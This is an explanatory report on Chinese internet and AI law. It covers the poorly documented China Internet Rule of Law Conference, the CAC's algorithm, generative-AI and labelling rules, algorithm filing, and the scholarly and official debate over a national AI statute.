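# The China Internet Rule of Law Conference (中国互联网法治大会) and Chinese debate on algorithm and AI law

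## What is recorded about the conference

The China Internet Rule of Law Conference (中国互联网法治大会) is described as a national conference on internet law that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) helps to organise. The CAC writes and enforces most Chinese rules on online content, data and algorithms. The conference's name is associated with the regulation of recommendation algorithms, the rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video), and the question of whether China should pass a single national statute on AI.

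Almost none of that description is documented. Web and news searches for the exact name, in Chinese and English, found no programme, report or official page for any edition. The searches by year covered only 2017 to 2019, 2021 and 2023 to 2025, and none of the searches went directly through the sites of the CAC, the Internet Society of China, Legal Daily or People's Daily Online. The conference may still have taken place, but its organisers, dates, sessions and speakers are unknown.

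The conference's setting is much better documented than the conference itself. The CAC has its own law department, and its officials organise or speak at several law forums whose names are hard to tell apart in English.

### The regulator and its law bureau

The CAC (国家网信办) is a state body, and the same institution is also a Communist Party body called the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (中央网信办). Its website carries both names, and its deputy heads hold a title under each.

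The CAC (国家网信办) leads on internet matters but shares the work with other agencies. Article 3 of its 2019 rules on online content, *网络信息内容生态治理规定*, makes it responsible for coordinating content governance and supervision nationwide. Other ministries act within their own remits, and local cyberspace offices coordinate the same work in their areas. This is one reason several agencies sign some of the rules in this field.

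The Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law (网络法治局) handles legal work within the CAC, which also has a separate Bureau of Cyber Law Enforcement and Supervision. Their titles suggest that the first bureau is responsible for making and teaching law and the second for inspections and penalties, but titles are weak evidence of how the bureaus divide their work in practice.

Li Changxi (李长喜), a former head of the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law, had become a deputy head of the CAC by November 2026. *2026年“E法同行”全国网络法治主题宣传收官总结暨上海站活动在沪启动* (2026), a report on the CAC's news site, 中国网信网, gives him that rank under both of the agency's names. It covers an event in Shanghai on 23 November 2026 that closed the year's "E法同行" campaign, a touring programme of public legal education. As reported, Li's speech was about legal education and did not discuss algorithms or AI. He called for correct ideological direction, attention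 to what the public wants, new teaching methods, and cooperation between departments.

Other deputy heads of the CAC also speak at law events. Yang Jianwen opened a law forum in Wuzhen in the same month, and Wang Song spoke at a meeting on internet law in Beijing in December 2023. A report that "a deputy head of the CAC" addressed a law event is therefore not enough to identify the official or the event.

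### What cyber rule of law means

Cyber rule of law (网络法治) is the official Chinese term for governing the internet through legislation, enforcement, courts and public legal education. The government's fullest statement of it is the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Law-Based Cyberspace Governance in the New Era*, published on 16 March 2023. The English text translates 法治 as both "law-based governance" and "rule of law", and the two phrases usually stand for this same word in other translated documents.

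The white paper has six parts, which China Daily (2023) summarised on its release. The first states the general commitment to the rule of law in cyberspace, and the last covers international exchange. The middle four match the components of the term quite closely: building the legal system, keeping order online, defending fairness and justice, and raising public awareness of the law. Zhao Jiaming, head of publicity for the Shanghai party committee, listed the same four at the November event as legislation, enforcement, the administration of justice and legal education. He attributed the call to plan them together to Xi Jinping.

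The Shanghai programme gives a fair idea of what officials file under each. 中国网信网's *E法同行 向上向海｜立法有民意，反诈护民生，智能当向善* (2026) describes the acts one by one:

- For legislation, a subdistrict official and a pupil from a private school told how they took part in the consultation on a draft law against online violence. The pupil had surveyed the school and proposed better protection for minors and a fast complaints procedure on platforms.
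- For enforcement, police officers from the city's districts told stories of fraud prevention in the manner of stand-up comedy.
- For the courts, performers worked through a Shanghai case, concluded in September 2026, about the use of AI to synthesise a person's voice.

The event itself consisted of legal education, which continued afterwards. *“E法同行”上海收官站有哪些看点？* (2026), a preview by the Shanghai news outlet 上观新闻, announced talks for residents, cybersecurity firms and internet workers on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The “E法同行” campaign had already visited Sichuan, Jiangxi, Ningxia and Liaoning.

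Most of the material on "rule of law" concerns how the state sets legal duties for platforms and users, enforces them, and teaches people about them. The Chinese usage also includes the idea that law binds the government, which English readers may expect to be the main meaning. The Shanghai preview lists strict, standardised and fair enforcement among the policy's achievements, and at the closing event Wang Limin of the Ministry of Justice wanted leading officials to get better at managing the internet by legal means.

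Teaching the public about internet law is an administrative duty. The reporters 任 and 张, writing about an earlier tour that began in Guiyang in February 2025, cite the principle that whoever makes, enforces or administers a law must also publicise it. They give the example of a forest police bureau in Yunnan whose short-video account has more than 12 million followers. If every body that handles internet law has to publicise it, one would expect many forums, tours and conferences on the subject, with overlapping organisers.

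### Laws, regulations and departmental rules

By December 2025, China had issued more than 190 pieces of internet legislation, according to 上观新闻. The figure is not broken down by legal rank, although rank is important. National legislation below the constitution has three main tiers, and AI now appears in all three.

| Rank | Who makes it | Example that touches AI |
|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | The National People's Congress, which is the national legislature, or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, which now has a provision specifically on AI |
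| State Council regulation (行政法规) | The State Council, China's cabinet | Network Data Security Management Regulations, with duties for generative AI providers that handle network data |
| Departmental rule (部门规章) | A ministry or an agency such as the CAC, alone or with others | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services |

A lower-ranking legal text may not contradict a higher-ranking one. China's Legislation Law also bars departmental rules, including the CAC's, from reducing the rights of citizens and organisations or adding to their duties without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. Departmental rules therefore tend to open by citing the higher-ranking texts they are based on. Article 1 of the Interim Measures (国家网信办, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) names four laws, which deal with cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and progress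 in science and technology.

The same document shows how such a rule is made. The CAC adopted the Interim Measures at an executive meeting on 23 May 2023. Six other bodies agreed to them: the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The heads of all seven signed the measures on 10 July, and they took effect on 15 August. The legislature did not vote on them. The CAC issued the 2019 content rules in its own name, and only its director, Zhuang Rongwen, signed them.

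Rules in the lowest tier are attractive because they can be made quickly. 中国网信网 refers to the CAC's "小快灵" (small, quick and nimble) legislation on AI. However, such rules can go only as far as the laws above them allow.

Titles are a poor guide to rank. The Interim Measures and the Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services both use the word 办法 ("measures"), but the former are a departmental rule and the latter, which the 2019 content rules cite among their higher authorities, are a State Council regulation. The reliable way to tell a text's rank is to check who issued it. Some influential documents fall outside the three tiers, including the opinions on AI disputes that the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued in September 2026 to guide judges.

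### Events with similar names

The conference is hard to identify, in large part because of translation. English writers translate two common Chinese terms, 互联网 ("internet") and 网络 ("network", often "cyber"), as "internet", so an English phrase such as "internet rule of law conference" could stand for several Chinese names. None of the events below has a documented connection with the China Internet Rule of Law Conference, so a speech at one of them is not evidence of what anyone said at that conference.

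The law forum of the China Internet Civilization Conference closely matches the description of a CAC event on internet law, but it is one session of a larger gathering on online conduct and culture. Beijing Normal University (BNU) Law School's *Build a Clean Cyberspace with Good Laws and Sound Governance* (2025) records the forum held in Hefei on 10 June 2025. The CAC's law and enforcement bureaus organised it with BNU. The hosts were BNU Law School, the China Cyberspace Security Association and the newspaper Legal Daily.

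A second law forum meets at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, a town in Zhejiang province. The conference has been an international organisation based in Beijing since July 2022. 法治网's *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会将于11月2日至5日举行* (2026) announced that the 2026 summit would run from 2 to 5 November, with 27 sub-forums, and that the Zhejiang provincial government would handle the arrangements. *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会网络法治论坛举行* (孙, 2026) reports that the CAC, Beijing Normal University and the Shanghai High People's Court organised the law forum on 4 November. Its theme was using law to steer AI towards good ends, and its speakers came from China, Brazil, Laos, Britain, Indonesia and Mozambique.

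The organisers at Wuzhen change from year to year, so it is risky to infer who organised an undocumented edition. China Daily (2021) names Tsinghua University as host of the sub-forum of 27 September 2021, with its law school and the website of Legal Daily as co-organisers. The agenda included algorithm regulation. China Daily (2019) announced an event in Wuzhen for 5 December 2019 whose name is even closer to the conference's, the World Forum on Rule of Law in Internet. *Internet judiciary* (Hou, 2019) reports that the Supreme People's Court hosted the forum and that the guests were chief justices, judges and lawyers from about 20 countries and regions. Four of its six topics concerned online courts, data protection, platform liability and AI in judicial work. The World Internet Conference also held a smaller exchange meeting on internet law in Beijing on 6 December 2023, at which Wang Song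 spoke. *WIC holds exchange meeting on rule of law on internet* (World Internet Conference, 2023) places it on the organisation's activity day for members.

The China Internet Conference (中国互联网大会) is a general industry event, though its Chinese name differs from that of the missing Rule of Law Conference by only two characters. The Internet Society of China, an industry association, organises it. The three-day 25th edition opened in Beijing on 8 July 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *25th China Internet Conference kicks off in Beijing* (2026).

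Legal scholars have their own conference, the Digital Rule of Law Conference (数字法治大会). It is run by the cyber and information law association of the China Law Society, the official national body for legal scholarship. The association combined the third edition with its annual meeting in 2025, according to the programme (中国法学会网络与信息法学研究会, 2025). It also ran a conference on the global governance of AI in Beijing on 25 July 2026, hosted by the University of International Business and Economics. 刘 (2026), in *2026人工智能全球治理会议在京举行*, names the association's president as Jiang Wei, who is also a deputy head of the Supreme People's Court's advisory committee.

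The China Information Security Law Conference (中国信息安全法律大会), an older series with a similar name, began in 2010. 西安交通大学's *【预告】第七届中国信息安全法律大会* (2016) announced the seventh edition for December 2016 in Shanghai, for about 250 people. The planned organisers were Xi'an Jiaotong University, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and two centres for internet law, which were to work under the guidance of several unnamed government departments.

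The CAC also holds a national conference to set its plans for internet legislation. *China's internet regulator vows stronger legislation, enforcement*, from the regulatory news service MLex, reports one at which the agency promised to advance important internet laws and do more legal work involving foreign countries. Someone describing it loosely in English could easily call it an "internet rule of law conference", since it is a national meeting on internet law run by the CAC. But the meeting is about the year's work, so a report of it would cover what the regulator intends to do, with no sign of the open debate among scholars, judges and companies that the forums advertise.

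## Rules for algorithms and generative AI

There is no known record of the conference's own sessions, so evidence of what officials and scholars said about the rules comes mainly from reports of other meetings. Readers need to know the rules to understand those reports.

China regulates algorithms and generative AI mainly through two departmental rules. The Algorithm Provisions (互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定) have governed recommendation algorithms since 1 March 2022. The Interim Measures on generative AI followed in August 2023 and use the registration procedure set out in the Algorithm Provisions.

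### The Algorithm Provisions

The CAC published a draft on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September, according to *Translation* (2021) by DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy. A commentary translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out that the E-Commerce Law and the consumer protection law had already addressed problems such as price discrimination. The Personal Information Protection Law, passed a week before the draft appeared, also covers automated decisions. In September 2021, the CAC and eight other departments gave themselves about three years to build a comprehensive system for governing algorithms.

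According to a newspaper report of the 国家网信办 announcement in January 2022, the official reasons for the rule include algorithmic discrimination, addictive design, and "大数据杀熟", the practice of using data on regular customers to charge them more. The announcement describes these as challenges to ideological security, social fairness and users' rights, in that order.

The CAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator issued the final text. Their heads signed it on 31 December 2021, and it took effect on 1 March 2022, according to the official version from the CAC (国家网信办). The English wording below follows Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*.

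Article 2 covers anyone who uses algorithms to provide information to users online in mainland China. It lists five kinds of algorithm: those that generate or synthesise content, personalise recommendations, rank and select, filter search results, or dispatch work and make decisions. The article therefore applies to video feeds, search engines and food-delivery platforms.

Many of the duties concern content. Providers must promote "mainstream value orientations" on home pages, trending lists and pop-up windows. They may not use algorithms to manipulate trending topics or influence public opinion, and they may not design models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

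A provider must tell users that it uses recommendation algorithms and publish their basic principles, purposes and main workings. Article 17 requires it to offer either an option that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off, which must take effect at once. Users must also be able to select or delete the personal tags used for recommendations.

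The limits on pricing and on managing workers are looser. Article 21 bars sellers from using algorithms to impose "unreasonable" differences in price or other terms based on a customer's preferences or buying habits. Article 20 requires platforms that dispatch work, such as food delivery platforms, to protect workers' pay, rest and leave, and to improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay, hours, rewards and penalties. It sets no minimum pay, no maximum hours and no limit on how fast riders must deliver.

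The penalties differ in the same way. For breaches of the opt-out, disclosure and filing duties, regulators can issue warnings and order corrections. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend its information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, unless higher-ranking legislation already sets the penalty. For breaches of the pricing and labour articles, the Provisions only refer regulators to other laws and rules, so the protection of riders and overcharged customers depends on how strong those are.

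The final text is stricter than the draft in some places and weaker in others:

- The draft's fines ran from 5,000 to 30,000 yuan and did not apply to the opt-out itself. The final text raised them and extended them to the opt-out.
- The agencies added duties towards elderly users, a ban on algorithmically generated fake news, a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic conduct, and a requirement for ethics review inside companies.
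- They dropped a ban on discriminatory or biased user tags.
- In the draft, users whom an algorithm seriously affected had a right to demand an explanation and a remedy. The final text instead requires the provider to explain and to bear responsibility "according to the law", without the explicit right to a remedy.

### Algorithm filing, with an example

Algorithm filing (算法备案) is the duty to register details of an algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It applies only to services "with public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities". *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a commentary the CAC published in March 2022, justifies the extra duty by citing the national security risks of such services. The Provisions do not define the phrase, but it most naturally covers services on which large numbers of strangers can post, comment or organise.

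A new shopping app that ranks goods for each customer by browsing history, and also carries livestreams and public comments, would fall under the Provisions because of the ranking alone. Whether it must file depends on whether regulators think the livestreams and comments give it the power to shape opinion. An online shop with the same ranking but no public discussion could argue that it need not file, though it would still have to offer customers the opt-out.

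If the app has to file, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Within ten working days of opening, the company enters its name, the form of service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information it intends to publish in an online system.
2. The national or provincial cyberspace office has 30 working days to respond. If the papers are complete, it registers the algorithm, issues a number and publishes the filing. If they are incomplete, it refuses and explains why.
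3. The company displays the number prominently in the app, with a link to the published information.
4. It reports any change within ten working days, and cancels the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

The app can therefore operate for weeks before it has a filing number. As Article 25 is written, the office checks whether the filing is complete, and nothing in the article allows it to reject a complete filing because it objects to the algorithm. Closer scrutiny comes from inspections and from a separate security assessment that the same providers must carry out.

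If a customer opts out of personalised recommendations, the app must stop using her browsing history to choose goods for her. It can still rank them by sales or price, because a non-personalised option satisfies Article 17. She can also delete a tag such as "new parent". If the app detects that she buys the same coffee every week without comparing prices, and raises the price for her alone, it very probably breaches Article 21. A discount for first-time buyers is harder to judge, since the Provisions do not define an unreasonable difference.

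### The Interim Measures

The Interim Measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 of the text from the CAC (国家网信办) excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A bank that tests a model internally has no obligations under the Measures, but it would if it used the same model in a chatbot for its customers. The Measures can also cover a foreign service that reaches the mainland public, and the CAC can have other bodies block the service if it breaks the rules.

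Providers must use training data and foundation models from lawful sources. They may not infringe intellectual property, and they need consent or another legal basis to use personal information. They must take effective measures to improve the accuracy and diversity of the data. Companies that use human annotators must write clear annotation rules, train the annotators and check samples of their work.

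The content duties cover more than accuracy. Providers and users must uphold "socialist core values" and may not generate material that, for example, incites subversion, promotes terrorism or damages the national image. Providers must also take measures against discrimination. When providers find illegal output, they must stop and remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities.

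Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a "producer" of online content, a category from the CAC's 2019 content rules. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng argue that this category fits people and organisations that create or publish content themselves, whereas a chatbot's output also depends on what its users ask. They conclude that the extent of the provider's responsibility is still unclear, and that a service agreement cannot shift all of it to the user.

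Article 17 requires generative services with public-opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 Algorithm Provisions. This needed no new filing system, since those provisions already listed algorithms that generate content.

In practice, filing may be closer to licensing than the word implies. Sun and Zeng report that by 4 September 2023 eleven companies had completed filings and "received approval" to offer generative services to the public. They add that some of these companies may have filed voluntarily to reduce later risk.

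### What changed between April and July 2023

The CAC released its draft of the Interim Measures on 11 April 2023. *Translation* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) gives the draft in English. The July version is clearly less strict.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No express exemption | Exempt if there is no service to the public |
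| Security assessment | Submission to the CAC before any public service | Only for services that can shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure accuracy and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to improve them |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Illegal output | Retraining or similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Correction through retraining or other means, with no deadline |
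| Profiling from user input | Banned | No specific ban |
| Users' real identity | Required | No specific requirement |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where higher-ranking texts set no penalty | No fine of its own |

The changes to the rules on training data and output matter most for developers. The draft required companies to ensure that both were true, while the final text requires reasonable effort. No company can guarantee the truth of a vast body of internet text or of everything a model produces.

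Some of the other concessions changed less than they appear to. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) notes that the final text dropped the sentence making providers responsible for the legality of their data sources, but Article 7 still requires them to use data from lawful sources. The draft's real-name clause was based on the Cybersecurity Law, so deleting it does not remove any requirements in that law. Article 21 likewise directs regulators to apply first the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and other higher-ranking texts, which can include fines.

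The CAC's reasons for relaxing the draft are less certain. Sun and Zeng attribute several changes to comments from industry and legal experts, and name Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime among the companies involved. The CAC adopted its text 13 days after consultation closed on 10 May, which would fit a quick response to objections. It had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it for the final version, including ministries responsible for promoting technology and industry. The Kobe University scholar 川島 (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes the result as an abrupt turn from control towards innovation. That fairly describes the change in developers' obligations, but the list of forbidden political content hardly changed.

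### Labelling rules and the Cybersecurity Law

The main later addition is the labelling rules for AI-generated content (人工智能生成合成内容标识办法), in force since 1 September 2025. The CAC, the industry and public security ministries and the broadcasting regulator issued them in March 2025. The official explanation carried by zgm.cn gives false information and damage to the online environment as reasons for the rules, and presents them as adding detail to labelling duties that earlier departmental rules had created.

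The text from 国家网信办 distinguishes explicit labels from implicit ones. An explicit label is one users can plainly notice, such as words, a sound or a graphic. An implicit label is in the file's data, where users would not normally see it.

According to CCTV's report of the 国家网信办 announcement, a chatbot can put a notice in the text or beside it on the screen. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a rhythmic signal. A picture needs a visible mark, and a video needs one on its opening frame and around the player. The implicit label records that the content is synthetic, identifies the service provider, and includes a reference number.

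The duties also apply to people who did not make the content. Users must declare synthetic material when they post it, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter or forge a label. App stores must ask whether an app offers AI generation and check its labelling materials. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must first set out the user's responsibilities in an agreement and then keep a record for at least six months. Providers must also include labelling materials when they complete the older procedures of algorithm filing and security assessment.

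The labelling rules probably rank below the two earlier departmental rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content* (2025) sent them to local offices as an official communication, whereas agency heads signed the departmental rules as formal orders. The labelling rules also cite the departmental rules as part of their legal basis and set no fines of their own.

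The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law is the first provision on AI at the level of a law, as 中国网信网 reported in November 2026. It can give later departmental rules a firmer basis, but how far it widens the CAC's powers depends on its wording. A report on the Wuzhen law forum that the CAC co-organised that month still describes the system as basic laws plus specialised rules for algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

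### Four meetings, 2021 to 2025

Tsinghua University hosted the law sub-forum at Wuzhen on 27 September 2021, the day after consultation on the draft Algorithm Provisions closed. The World Internet Conference programme is only an announced agenda. It lists algorithm regulation, platform responsibility and data governance but names no speakers, so it does not show what anyone argued.

The next meeting was the law forum at the first China Internet Civilization Conference, held in Beijing on 19 November 2021. The Supreme People's Court's *SPC vice-president attends forum on rule of law in cyberspace* (2021) reports a speech there by Yang Linping, a vice-president of the court, but does not name the forum's organisers. Yang argued that courts should work with other departments to protect personal information, and pointed to internet courts, rules for online litigation and a judicial interpretation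 on face recognition. The CAC had adopted the Algorithm Provisions internally three days earlier, but the report does not mention them.

Both rules were in force by the World Internet Conference exchange in Beijing on 6 December 2023. There, Wang Song of the CAC described the progress of internet law in China to about 100 representatives of member companies. The report of the meeting then lists five principles of the CAC's work, including acting early against risks from new technology and balancing development with security. It attributes them to the meeting as a whole, so they may not be Wang's words. Heads of CAC divisions also discussed cybersecurity, data and AI with the companies, but the report doesn't include the questions or answers.

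The Hefei forum of 10 June 2025, which the CAC co-organised, has the fullest record because BNU Law School summarises each speech. The most direct complaint came from Ding Daoqin, head of legal research at the short-video company Douyin Group. Ding argued that copyright and personal information law restrict the use of public data so tightly that developers lack good training material. Ding also considered the category of "generative AI service provider" too broad and wanted clearer duties for each party. The Interim Measures do define the category broadly. It covers anyone who uses the technology to provide a service, including through a programming interface, so it can include both a model's developer and a company that builds an app on top of the model.

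Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, viewed Chinese AI governance more favourably. According to Wu, it emphasises flexibility, and clear, predictable rules leave room for innovation while setting a minimum level of safety. Wu was not responding to Ding, and their positions are partly compatible, since Ding was asking for the clarity that Wu praised.

Another speaker, Diao Yunyun of Tencent, called for stricter duties on platforms whose recommendation algorithms direct viewers to pirated films. Gao Huandong of Lenovo explained that data collected directly, data bought and data gathered by web crawlers each need their own compliance checks. Xu Qianhua said that an AI security governance committee had responded to the shortage of data by opening a platform of Chinese-language training text in early 2025, free to academics, small firms and developers. The platform increases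 the supply of data but does not resolve Ding's legal question about public data.

### Does algorithm filing work?

The filing system has drawn more specific criticism. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, an article in a Chinese social science journal, accepts that filing helps collect and publish information and encourages companies to regulate themselves, but argues that agencies do not fully perform their filing duties, that the rules are incomplete, and that supporting systems are missing. Its proposals include giving agencies a clear duty to accept filings and review them for procedure, setting standards for different classes of algorithm, telling applicants what they need to correct, and sharing filing information between departments.

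The criticism is persuasive because the rules rely so heavily on filing. A user who sees a filing number on an app can tell that the company submitted a complete set of papers, but not whether anyone examined the self-assessment or whether the algorithm treats her fairly.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) defends the filing system in its March 2022 commentary as a form of flexible governance. It argues that filing informs the regulator and the public and gives companies a reason to check themselves, without putting every service through the same heavy procedure. The commentary predates the filing of generative AI services, so it answers the objection only in general terms. The CAC also concedes that filing "still need[s] to be further refined". The two sides agree on the purpose of filing and the need for better rules, but differ on how serious the gaps are. The CAC's defence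 is weakest on the agencies' own performance, which a light procedure does not excuse.

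## The case for and against a national AI law

China still had no national AI law in November 2026, although the government had promised to speed up work on one. Legal scholars have written complete drafts. The main disagreements are about how soon to legislate and how much a single statute should cover.

### The yearly legislative plans

The State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress each publish a yearly legislative plan. According to Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, earlier plans included a comprehensive, standalone AI law, but the work then shifted towards promoting the technology's healthy development. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that the legislature included AI in its 2025 and 2026 plans, but no official draft has appeared.

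The State Council combines the two ideas in its 2026 plan, promising to speed up comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI ("加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法"). The legislature's plan, released the same day, 11 May, is more cautious. As quoted in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026), it calls for the bodies concerned to press on with research and drafting, and to schedule a review as circumstances allow ("视情"). The legislature, which would have to pass the law, has therefore not committed to considering it in 2026.

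The plans also do not specify whether there will be one statute. The word 立法 can mean a single law or legislation in general. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) lists further work the State Council promised on data, computing power, algorithms, cybersecurity, supply chains and the main uses of AI.

Official statements became more ambitious during the year. In March, Justice Minister He Rong promised only faster research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026). On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up "基础性综合性立法" (foundational and comprehensive legislation) and to introduce separate rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) gives no date for a draft.

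### The scholars' draft of March 2024

The scholars' draft has no official status, but it shows what a comprehensive law might contain. It is available in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law is listed first among its seven drafters. Five of the others are academics at other universities, and the seventh, Cheng Ying, is an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

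The draft has 96 articles in nine chapters. The first chapter sets out general principles, and a long second chapter covers promoting AI, with state support for computing power, public data, open-source projects and training. The next four cover users' rights, the duties of developers and providers, supervision, and special uses such as courts, medicine and self-driving cars. The last three cover international cooperation, liability, and definitions and exemptions. Existing departments would each supervise their own field under a national coordination mechanism, and the draft does not create a single AI regulator.

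The strictest duties apply to "critical AI", which Article 50 defines as:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure;
- AI with a significant impact on people's life, freedom or dignity;
- foundation models (general models on which others build) that reach a certain level of computing power, parameters and use;
- anything else that laws or State Council regulations add.

The draft gives no figures for when a foundation model counts as critical, so regulators would largely decide. A provider would have seven working days to register a system after being notified that it is critical. The provider would also need a safety unit, a named person in charge, an emergency plan and a risk assessment at least once a year. Providers of other AI would have to assess the risks before launch and again after major changes.

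The category also affects who has to prove what in court. A diagnostic system would probably count as critical because it affects patients' lives, so if it missed a tumour, its provider would have to pay compensation unless the provider could prove that it was not at fault. If a recipe app's advice injured someone, that person would normally have to show that the app's provider had breached a duty under the law.

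Providers of foundation models would share liability for damage if they knew, or should have known, that someone was using the model illegally and did nothing. Fines for serious breaches could reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, compared with a maximum of 100,000 yuan under the Algorithm Provisions.

Article 95 exempts personal and family use, scientific research, and free and open-source AI. It leaves military AI to the Central Military Commission. Read literally, the open-source exemption would free even a very large model from the duties for critical AI if the developer gave it away under an open licence. A company that sold a service built on that model would still be liable for the service under Article 90.

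Scholars have written rival drafts of an AI law, including a model law drafted at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a newer text from Zhejiang University. The Zhejiang team released its 99-article draft on 24 September 2026, after visiting more than 20 AI and internet companies. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) reports that scholars think the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and the burden on small firms.

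The Zhejiang draft would instead have regulators assess a particular version of a system for a particular use. Sun Xiaoxia, who presented the draft, says in Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) that risk comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliable its judgement is, and how much the task matters. For example, a system might be safe for routine medical scans but not for rare diseases. This approach is more precise than a fixed list of critical systems, but harder to apply. Sun accepts that the team still has to work out how to test a system's judgement and how large a mismatch is too large.

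### A comprehensive law now or later

At a public discussion on 20 September 2026, Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, called for faster work on a Basic AI Law (人工智能基本法). China Science Daily's *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (2026) reports Li's argument that AI now acts in the real world and that agents (systems that carry out tasks for their users) are becoming deeply involved in markets. This creates problems for property rights, transactions, platform liability and the way courts establish facts. Li wanted rules on agents' identity, authorisation, records and control. These are good reasons for new rules, but they do not show that the rules must all be in one law.

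A better argument for a statute is that it would outrank departmental rules. Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) quotes the lawyer Zeng Lin on the Interim Measures, which bar developers from infringing intellectual property when they train models. Zeng explains that because the Measures are only a departmental rule, a court can use them to help decide how careful a developer should have been, but not as the direct basis for finding copyright infringement. The newspaper adds that ministries legislating separately tend to leave gaps between their fields.

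Local laws have a similar limit. Experts and local legislators told Outlook Weekly, in *AI立法地方探路* (2026), that liability, citizens' rights and cross-regional problems need national legislation. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI laws in 2022, and Jiangsu province and cities including Nanjing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou were drafting their own in 2026. Some of these drafts go further than the national rules. Jiangsu's would require providers to explain, on request, algorithmic decisions that may affect people's rights in fields such as health care and finance. Under Hangzhou's, authorities would act against employers who use AI as a pretext for dismissals.

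The alternative is to keep using the narrow, quickly made rules that the CAC calls "小快灵" legislation. In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi Zhenfeng, a law researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that these rules have dealt effectively with real problems, and that AI's uses differ so much between industries that a law covering all of them could end up as empty principles. Court cases and local laws can also show what works before the legislature puts it in a statute.

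Zhi still supports an eventual unified law, so he sees these as stages. The right time depends on how well lawmakers understand the technology's development, its practical uses and how well existing rules work. Zhi also wants to give algorithm filing and safety assessment a higher legal rank when the time is right, so he largely accepts the argument about rank. Zhang Linghan likewise told Outlook Weekly that local legislators are exploring the way for national law.

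The CAC's website, 中国网信网, lists the agency's own rules together with faster national legislation as parts of one legal foundation for AI, rather than presenting the rules as a substitute for a statute. Li Shuguang, as reported, did not call for an end to narrow rules, so the two sides differ mostly about timing.

However, several experts in the Procuratorate Daily article mention the Collingridge dilemma: a new technology becomes harder to regulate if lawmakers wait until its risks are clear. Zhi's conditions are sensible, but AI changes so fast that lawmakers may never feel the conditions are fully met.

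A few scholars have doubts about a national AI law that waiting would not resolve. At a symposium at Tongji University in June 2026, Zhou Hanhua, secretary-general of the China Law Society's cyber and information law association, warned against copying foreign laws and against the illusion that legislation can prevent extreme risks, and questioned whether strict regulation in advance prevents harm. Wang Linghao of Zhejiang University called for restraining "the impulse to legislate". Fudan University's *AI Agent Safety and Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2026) summarises their speeches only briefly, so it is unclear whether either would accept a modest statute.

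### The Wuzhen forums of 2025 and 2026

There is no record of a session on a national AI law at the China Internet Rule of Law Conference. But officials discussed AI legislation on 9 November 2025 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, in what China Daily calls a "subforum on law-based cyberspace governance".

Speakers at the conference supported more AI law in general terms. Jiang (2025) reports in *Officials call for legal 'red lines' to guide AI growth* that Li Mingzheng, a vice-minister of justice, promised to set precise legal "red lines and high lines". Yang Jianwen of the CAC called for better laws and policies, ethical guidelines, faster work on technical standards and stronger enforcement against abuses. Jiang does not report either official calling for a single statute. Zhu Yapin, Beijing's chief prosecutor, described offences against AI companies, such as deleting their training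 data or stealing data from their cloud servers.

Liu Taizong, who heads the economic crime department at China's top prosecution office, referred more clearly to a statute at the Wuzhen law forum on 4 November 2026. He said that prosecutors would work with legislative and administrative bodies on legal frameworks "such as the AI law". China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026) gives no further details of the law.

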